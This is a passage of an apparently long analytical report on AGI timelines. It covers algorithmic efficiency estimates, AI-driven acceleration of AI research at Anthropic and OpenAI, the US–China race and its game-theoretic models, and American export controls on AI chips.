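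MIRI's figure includes later stages of training and instead measures how fast compute requirements fall after some model has first reached a given level. Catching up can be easier than leading, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation. The figure doesn't count the compute that went into the large model.

The 16 and the 60 come from the same data. Each level of ability gave its own rate, from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16 and a weighted average of 57. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which had used a lot of compute for their level of ability. Excluding them reduced the average to 44 but left the median at 16. The critic accepted this, but still distrusted a method whose results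 were so scattered, and noted that newer models may be better at benchmarks than at real work.

Estimates can also agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates of algorithmic progress, each about three- or fourfold a year, have different explanations. One concerns the cost of running models, not training them, and mostly reflects distillation. The opinion piece from Epoch AI estimates about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

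### How much comes from architecture

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gains to particular inventions by training small models with and without them. Most of the inventions improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured advantage at that size was 7.9 times.

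The advantage grew with scale. It was 29-fold at a more demanding level of performance and, by extrapolation, about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. The researchers then estimated the gain from each change at 2023 compute levels.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7x | 16% |
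| Everything else they counted | 2.6x | 12% |
| All changes together | 3,360x | 100% |

The gains in the first two rows, 88% of the total, depend on scale. Ho's 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold total gain, so a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. Better data may explain part of it.

These shares depend on extending trends by several orders of magnitude from scaling experiments in which the largest transformer had 29 million weights. The researchers may also have underestimated LSTMs, which few people have tried to optimise at large scale. When they varied the difference between the two trends by 25%, the scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress.

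If the result holds, measured progress can continue for years without new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a transformer with a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. As compute grows, its advantage over an LSTM increases by 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

Since 2019, better data seems to have mattered more than better models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired published training recipes with text collections from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, improvements in data were worth a factor of 12 and improvements in models a factor of 3.7. All the recipes used transformers, so this doesn't contradict the large gain from replacing the LSTM. The experiments were small, with at most 10^19 FLOP per run. Large models may benefit less from carefully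 selected data, and some model changes mainly prevent large training runs from failing, which a small test can't show.

Architecture may be gaining importance again. Beren Millidge noted in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that DeepSeek and Google had recently adopted larger changes to the transformer than laboratories had made between 2022 and 2024.

### What a new architecture would do to the date

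If current methods suffice, a better architecture mostly gives a one-time gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the gain from the transformer at 10- to 50-fold at large scale. With effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, another invention of that size would bring AGI forward by 10 to 17 months. Even this may overstate the effect. The usual threefold yearly gain in efficiency includes past inventions, so a forecast that extends the trend already assumes more of them.

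An architecture whose advantage grows with scale would also make effective compute grow faster. Suppose a new design improved on the transformer the way the transformer improved on the LSTM. If training compute grew fivefold a year, the advantage would grow by about 75% a year. Effective compute would then grow 26-fold a year instead of 15-fold, which would shorten the remaining wait by about a sixth, in addition to the time saved by the one-time gain.

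Such a design would be hard to recognise, because it might look ordinary or even bad in small experiments. AI systems that search for new architectures would have the same problem unless they had a lot of compute for testing. The benefit would also depend on continued growth in compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms improve AI only up to a limit set by the available training compute. Beyond that limit, a new design would have no effect until developers got more chips.

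None of these calculations help if AGI requires something that current methods can't provide. *Continual Learning* argues that forecasters can only extrapolate from an existing trend, and that continual learning has shown no measurable progress. The small experiments at Meta and Google are some progress, but there are far too few of them to forecast a date. LeCun thinks that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human-level AI, but would not yet have reached it. Scaling up a new design would also take time. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer was published, although developers now have much more compute to devote to a promising idea.

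Even a modest chance that AGI requires something current methods lack can make a forecast considerably later. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that current methods suffice, and expects AGI to come much later if they don't. The forecaster's median date for AGI is then the date by which current methods, if they suffice, would have a 71% chance (0.5/0.7) of producing it, rather than a 50% chance. If the forecaster's confidence in current methods falls below 50%, the median depends on when someone invents what is missing.

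## How much does AI speed up its own development?

AI models already help to write, run and analyse the experiments behind the next generation of models. The resulting better models then do more of the research, which creates a feedback loop. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, though some people reserve the term for AI that builds its own successor without human help.

New ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Using AI to develop better AI will therefore keep accelerating progress only if AI's contribution grows fast enough to make up for that difficulty.

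### When the loop can sustain itself

A simple growth model gives the condition. If A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort, by people and AI systems together, then

yearly growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ / A^β

As before, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If R doubles permanently, algorithms eventually become 2^r times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, where r = λ/β.

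Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and doubling efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research. If r is above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency, which more than doubles research effort again. Progress then keeps accelerating without more chips or people. If r is below 1, each gain in efficiency is smaller than the one before, and progress slows.

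In the two cases below, one on each side of the threshold, λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| Doubling of efficiency | Time if r = 1.25 | Time if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 5.2 months | 7.1 months |
| Fifth | 3.4 months | 12 months |
| Tenth | 1.7 months | 29 months |
| All ten together | 2.9 years | 12.3 years |

At a constant pace, ten doublings would take five years. With r at 1.25, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in less than four years, which is impossible. Before then, algorithms would approach some limit or a shortage of chips would slow their progress.

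### How strong the loop is now

People still do much of the research, so the real loop is weaker than in this example. Tom Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate its strength in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Efficiency and research inputs have each grown about threefold a year, which puts r at about 1. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score based on many benchmarks, and estimate that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. The loop can therefore sustain itself if research effort doubles with every 4.5-point gain, or grows by roughly 15% per point.

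When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from AI. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity, though Cunningham and colleagues think they very likely overestimated it. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the reported gain works out to 9% per point, compounded.

At 9%, the loop has 60% of the strength needed to reach the threshold, but it still amplifies progress from other sources. If extra staff and chips make algorithms 10% more efficient, AI's help adds another 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, for a total of 25%. As long as staff and chips keep growing, progress in algorithms would eventually be two and a half times as fast as without AI's help. Because AI can speed up progress this much below the threshold, it is hard to tell from outside whether the threshold has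 been crossed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model and similarly concludes that rapid progress can occur below the threshold, and that a system can cross it before anyone notices an acceleration.

The 9% is also an average over a period when AI became much more useful to researchers, so the current figure is probably higher. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

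Even if AI progress becomes self-accelerating, it might not stay that way. AI helps most with problems where a computer can quickly check the result, such as making existing software run faster, and some of these gains are tightly limited. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" to end unless AI also starts to speed up the rest of AI development.

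AI could also speed up its own development in ways too narrow to produce AGI. It might become very good at optimising algorithms while improving slowly at jobs where success is hard to measure. A narrow system could still happen to discover something more general, such as a way for models to keep learning while in use, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Whether a lack of compute holds the loop back

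Researchers need chips to test their ideas. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest went to final training runs. Even AI systems that did research for free would have to share those chips.

How much AI speeds up its own development depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Suppose a laboratory gets 100 times as much research labour but no more chips. If labour and compute can partly replace each other and count equally, research effort grows tenfold, the square root of 100. If every idea needs a fixed amount of chip time, research effort stops growing once all the chips are in use.

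If labour and compute have equal weight in research and the supply of chips is fixed, doubling the AI labour raises research effort by only 41%. The value of r above which the loop sustains itself then rises to 2, unless better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. Economists have tried to measure how well labour can replace compute in AI research, but without a clear result. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

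Better researchers also choose better experiments. They reject weak ideas early, find tests that need less compute and catch bugs before a long run wastes a week of chip time. AI seems to be getting better at this. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Some research also needs little compute. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* argues that many improvements made after a model's main training come mostly from clever people thinking of new tricks, so abundant AI labour could speed them up a lot.

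But good judgement can get only so much out of a given supply of chips. If one experiment in twenty leads to a useful improvement, a researcher who always picked the right one would make twenty times as many improvements with the same chips. Any further gains would have to come from tests that use less computing power, and these can miss inventions that help mainly at large scale.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes compute as a limit that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown a lot, so the record doesn't settle how much compute limits research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible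 bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### What the laboratories measure

Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its shared software, but this share is a poor measure of how much faster research goes. Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies researchers more than doubled their output, if each line is as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic cautioned in a later report on its workforce that more code isn't necessarily better code, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

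Faster coding also leaves other steps to limit the pace of development. If coding takes half of a project's time, even instant coding makes the project only twice as fast. Human review of Claude's code became the main constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the company's AI agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond.

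Anthropic's other measure covers research tasks as well as code. It uses a scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. The tasks Claude leads may be small or easy parts of the research, so they could account for much less than 26% of the progress.

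OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 days for every day worked by its human researchers. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many people the agents could replace. Agents did very little high-level planning. When they succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time.

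Both companies calculated these figures from their own records, without an independent check. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, complains in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's investigation from August to October 2026 is the best outside evidence so far. Its researchers saw data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 when it included other sources of uncertainty, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble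 el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, but it only tentatively estimated how much AI contributed.

The result depends heavily on the method. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and only 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make 2026 look faster by comparison.

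Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that it contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's version. He gives it more weight because these skills matter most for the feedback loop. The same emphasis makes it a weaker guide to AGI, which also requires skills that are hard to test.

Doubling the pace of AI progress would also require algorithms to improve remarkably fast. If effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, doubling the pace means 225-fold growth. If training compute still grew fivefold, algorithms would have to become 45 times as efficient each year, instead of three times. That is possible, but the index may also have risen because Anthropic trained its models more heavily on the kinds of tasks in the index.

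Employees believe AI helps them far more than this. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort had doubled too, and the newer model scored less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5, the loop would be past the threshold. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and even large individual gains can be lost to waiting for reviews and chips. In May, METR (2026) had already urged Anthropic to improve its staff surveys with larger samples, different framing and more precise answer options.

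Anthropic has been more cautious about the overall pace. In September, its safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In early November, the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the investigation.

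Other evidence suggests that AI still struggles with the hardest parts of research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish largely agreed with METR, including on its conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In two case studies published in July, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. METR's November tests of AI-designed evaluations and Naam's analysis of OpenAI's data support the same conclusion. AI could still be speeding up its own development, because people can choose the questions while AI does most of the work of answering them.

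Better measures may help. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in late November OpenAI published the history of its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity doesn't depend on employees' opinions, but it covers only pretraining and can't separate AI's contribution from the effects of extra chips or better data.

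The date of AGI depends most on whether the faster pace lasts. If Anthropic made two years of progress in one year and then returned to its old pace, it would reach AGI one year sooner, while keeping the doubled pace would halve the remaining wait. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change. The case for a continuing acceleration rests on internal models that outsiders can't test.

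## Does rivalry between the United States and China speed up AI development?

Governments that fear losing a technological race can spend public money, approve power stations faster and regulate companies less. The United States and China have both done some of this since 2025. The public money is small compared with what American companies already spend, so rivalry has probably sped up AI more by making it politically harder to slow down than by adding funds.

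### What the two governments have done

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, subtitled "Winning the Race", which promised fewer rules for AI developers and faster permits for data centres, chip factories and power supplies. An executive order issued the same day offered federal land to large data-centre projects and shortened their environmental reviews. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which combines the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data for AI research. His order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. A month later he told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court.

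Congress is worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and have no American alternative that competes on price and performance. The report's first group of recommendations is about building such an alternative.

China's government has focused on spreading AI through the economy. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets of 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In October 2025 the Communist Party also called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that China may push harder for AGI itself.

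Public funding has been modest so far. China set up a national AI fund in 2025 with 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion, to invest over several years, while OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 alone. A crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme would be much larger. Each of those cost about 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year, which would now be around $125 billion, or an eighth of the roughly $1 trillion the world may invest in AI in 2027. If that money bought an eighth more effective compute, AGI would arrive about two weeks sooner, by the rule for one-time gains. If the government gave it all to one laboratory with a budget like OpenAI's, that laboratory would gain between five and six months, but many of its extra chips would come from other users.

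Faster permits could be worth more, because delays add up from one round of investment to the next. Saving three months in each of four rounds would save a year.

Rivalry also gives both sides an argument against restraint, since whoever slows down may lose the lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead of China's. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. If no lead is ever large enough, the argument against slowing down applies however far behind China is.

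### A model of racing

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins, where

score = capability − safety

The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

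Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 51%. A win is worth 0.8, so the team gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, so it also loses 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams keep cutting until their safety levels reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss from another 0.01 cut are both 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50%.

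With n teams, the safety level in this case is µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. These are the resulting chances of disaster:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
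| Two teams, less enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, capability counts for more (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowing how capable the teams are makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. When every team's capability is public, the safety level the leader chooses depends on how far ahead it is. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1.

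The model's scores determine which team finishes first but not when, so the model can't show that racing brings AGI forward. The teams also choose only once, can't copy one another and can't raise more money. *To regulate or not* (2019) adds time by having developers complete a number of steps, which they finish faster if they skip precautions. If skipping precautions made them 25% faster, a four-year race would take a little over three years. But developers who skip precautions in this model can also suffer a disaster and lose everything they have gained.

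Later work reaches a different conclusion about secrecy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance. The firms keep racing if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. Armstrong and colleagues had themselves warned that secrecy can make trust harder.

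Players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. A game is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that the country that believes it is behind will be more reckless than its rival.

### How close the race is

American companies have built every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed them by an average of 7 months up to December 2025, ranging from 4 to 14. In May 2026 CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of two months, but CAISI included unpublished tests, which a developer can't prepare for. In July CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the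 Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the test. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports an October 2026 estimate that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind. That figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single benchmark, LiveBench, and is hard to convert into months. In late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' index and the best American one 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article expects the lag to grow to as much as nine months because of tighter limits on renting American chips and stronger defences against copying.

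Open-weight models and Chinese models are different groups, although they now overlap heavily. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the leading open-weight models used to be almost always Meta's Llamas and now come from China. However, some Chinese developers keep their best models closed, and some American companies still release open ones.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. The best open-weight models were Chinese, so the best Chinese models were at most that far behind on the same index. This is consistent with the seven-month average, which covers 2023 to 2025.

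Britain's AI Security Institute measured open-weight models on hacking tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts them four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate, from October, of six to seven months on cyber skills.

The general figure of four months may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would make the gap almost eight months, close to CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek.

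Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is an example of the difference. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that it rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks. But a week after the model's release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5.

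### How progress crosses borders

Chinese laboratories stay this close with far less compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Chinese laboratories partly make up for this by copying. They can read published papers, hire researchers from rivals, or reconstruct a method once they know it works. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, and DeepSeek may have needed only a tenth of the compute.

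Chinese laboratories can also train on the outputs of better models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and the House Homeland Security Committee concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on it. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny it. Epoch AI guesses that the practice makes training several times more efficient, which would narrow a tenfold gap in compute but not close it. Laboratories that use it still have to do large-scale reinforcement learning themselves, and the leaders can keep their best models private.

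Copying helps followers catch up, but the date of AGI depends on the first developer to reach it. Open releases bring that date forward only if the leaders learn from them or work faster because of the competition, and both happen to some extent. DeepSeek, for example, has published new training methods and changes to the transformer that any American laboratory can use. But cheap open models also take customers from the leaders, which leaves them less money for the next model.

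### Earlier government programmes

In 1982, Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project, a roughly ten-year effort to build computers that could reason and converse. It spent more than 50 billion yen, roughly $400 million. The researchers chose logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from facts and rules written by people, and designed special parallel machines to run it. The machines worked, but ordinary computers soon matched their speed, and nobody found a way to get from logical rules to general intelligence.

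The American government responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade. It was meant to produce a self-driving military vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system for managing naval battles, all based on advances in machine intelligence. The program funded useful work on parallel computers and robot vehicles but did not bring general machine intelligence closer.

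The Manhattan Project and Apollo succeeded because scientists already understood the basic physics. By 1940 physicists in Britain had calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. The hard part was producing the material, and the project paid for several methods at once in case some failed. Apollo's engineers already knew how rockets and orbits worked. Anyone could also tell when each project had reached its goal.

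AI today has something in common with each pair. Scaling laws let developers predict part of what more compute will buy, which makes spending more like building a uranium plant. But nobody agrees on what counts as AGI, and scaling may not be enough to reach it. If current methods suffice, a crash programme would help, though private companies are already building on that scale. According to Epoch AI, their data-centre construction is already larger than the Manhattan and Apollo projects were at their peaks. If something essential is missing, the money could be wasted on the wrong approach, as it was in Japan's Fifth Generation project. More money couldn't have saved that project, because computers in the 1980s were far too slow for the methods that eventually worked.

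The Manhattan Project also shows that a race can speed up work even when the rival isn't seriously competing. Fear of a German bomb drove the project, but it continued after American investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was years behind. Support for Apollo, by contrast, faded once the race looked won, and NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing.

### How rivalry can slow progress

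Countries that see each other as rivals share less. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Secrecy also forces laboratories to rediscover what others already know. If secrecy and duplicated work reduced the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to 2.5-fold, the remaining wait for AGI would be about 7% longer. That would add more than three months to a four-year wait, far more than the two weeks saved by spending an extra $125 billion across the industry.

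Limits on where researchers can work could also slow AI development. According to Epoch AI, the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, so such limits would mostly hurt the United States, which is in the lead. In September 2025 the United States introduced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, which American technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The next month, China opened a new visa for young scientists and engineers. Some researchers would do the same work in another country, but those in China would have less compute, and their discoveries might take longer to reach the laboratories with the most chips.

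Racing could also delay AGI by causing an accident. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that developers in a race have less time for safety research at every level of capability. A serious accident might lead governments to impose restrictions.

### Competition between companies

American laboratories have closer rivals at home than in China. Between 5 February and 5 March 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released models that scored between 155 and 157 on Epoch AI's index, and the differences were well within the margin of error. The best Chinese model in the same data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, came out in April and scored about 152. An American company that delays a release by two months risks losing customers to another American company long before a Chinese one overtakes it.

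The timing also suggests that companies would have moved fast anyway. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a trend that began years before the White House published a plan to win the race. OpenAI's compute grew at about the same rate in 2025 as in 2024, even though DeepSeek's success alarmed Washington that January. Competition between companies also explains much of the secrecy. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave the competitive landscape as one reason for withholding details of the design.

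Even a company without rivals would have reasons to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* distinguishes three reasons developers move fast: they prefer rewards sooner, they bear only part of the shared risk, and they want to beat their competitors. If China dropped out of the race, the preference for earlier rewards would remain, and so would most of the desire to beat competitors, as long as several American companies were competing.

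These comparisons can't show what would have happened without China. Growth might have slowed in 2025 or 2026 if the American government had regulated AI more strictly or approved fewer data centres, and fear of China is one reason it didn't. The rivalry would have a much larger effect if the leading American companies wanted to slow down together, because competition at home would no longer push them forward. Chinese laboratories would probably reach the level the Americans had slowed down at within four to nine months. After that they would have nobody ahead of them to copy and, unless they got many more chips, only a fraction of the American companies' compute.

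## What do export controls and dependence on Taiwan do to the pace?

American law restricts which AI chips Chinese companies can buy, and most leading chips come from factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Export controls mainly change who gets the chips, so they slow China down but have little effect on when the first AGI arrives. A war over Taiwan would cut the supply for everyone and could delay AGI by years.

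### Who makes AI chips

One or a few companies dominate each step in making a leading AI chip, and none of them is Chinese.

| Step | Leading companies | Country | China's main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | United States | Huawei |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | SMEE |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT |
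| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | SJ Semiconductor |

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, but Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends its designs to TSMC. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon with lithography machines. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes machines that use it. Older machines can print fairly fine circuits by exposing each layer several times, but this is slower and causes more defects. After printing the processors, TSMC joins them to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), most of which come from South Korea.

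This concentration makes export controls possible. The United States doesn't make the lithography machines or most of the chips, but both depend on American software, parts and know-how. The United States claims legal authority over many foreign products made with that technology, so it can stop a Taiwanese factory from making advanced chips for a Chinese customer.

### American controls since 2022

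The United States cut Huawei off from much American technology in 2019, and the Dutch government has never let ASML sell EUV machines to China. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to all Chinese buyers, along with the equipment used to make such chips. Since then, exporters have needed a licence for the most powerful chips, and BIS has refused licences for China by default, with some exceptions, as C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) explains.

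The first rule covered chips that combined high performance with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links. BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20, which did arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed but read its memory faster. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model, so the H20 was much more useful than its slow arithmetic would imply. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s. In December 2024 BIS also restricted sales of HBM.

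The Trump administration has changed direction several times. In April 2025 it required a licence to export the H20, and in July it relented, but China then restricted H20 imports. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has the H100's processor and better memory. BIS began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States, a 25% tariff, and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers for domestic use.

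China then held up most of the deliveries. Several large internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 waited in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips there in the previous quarter, according to *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* in The Straits Times.

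Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers. In November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from avoiding the export limits this way. Suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This measure is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, a twentieth of the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B.

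The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that existing data centres have 90 days to get approval. BIS now claims its 2023 rule already banned this kind of renting. But BIS had previously advised companies that export rules didn't cover computing sold as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

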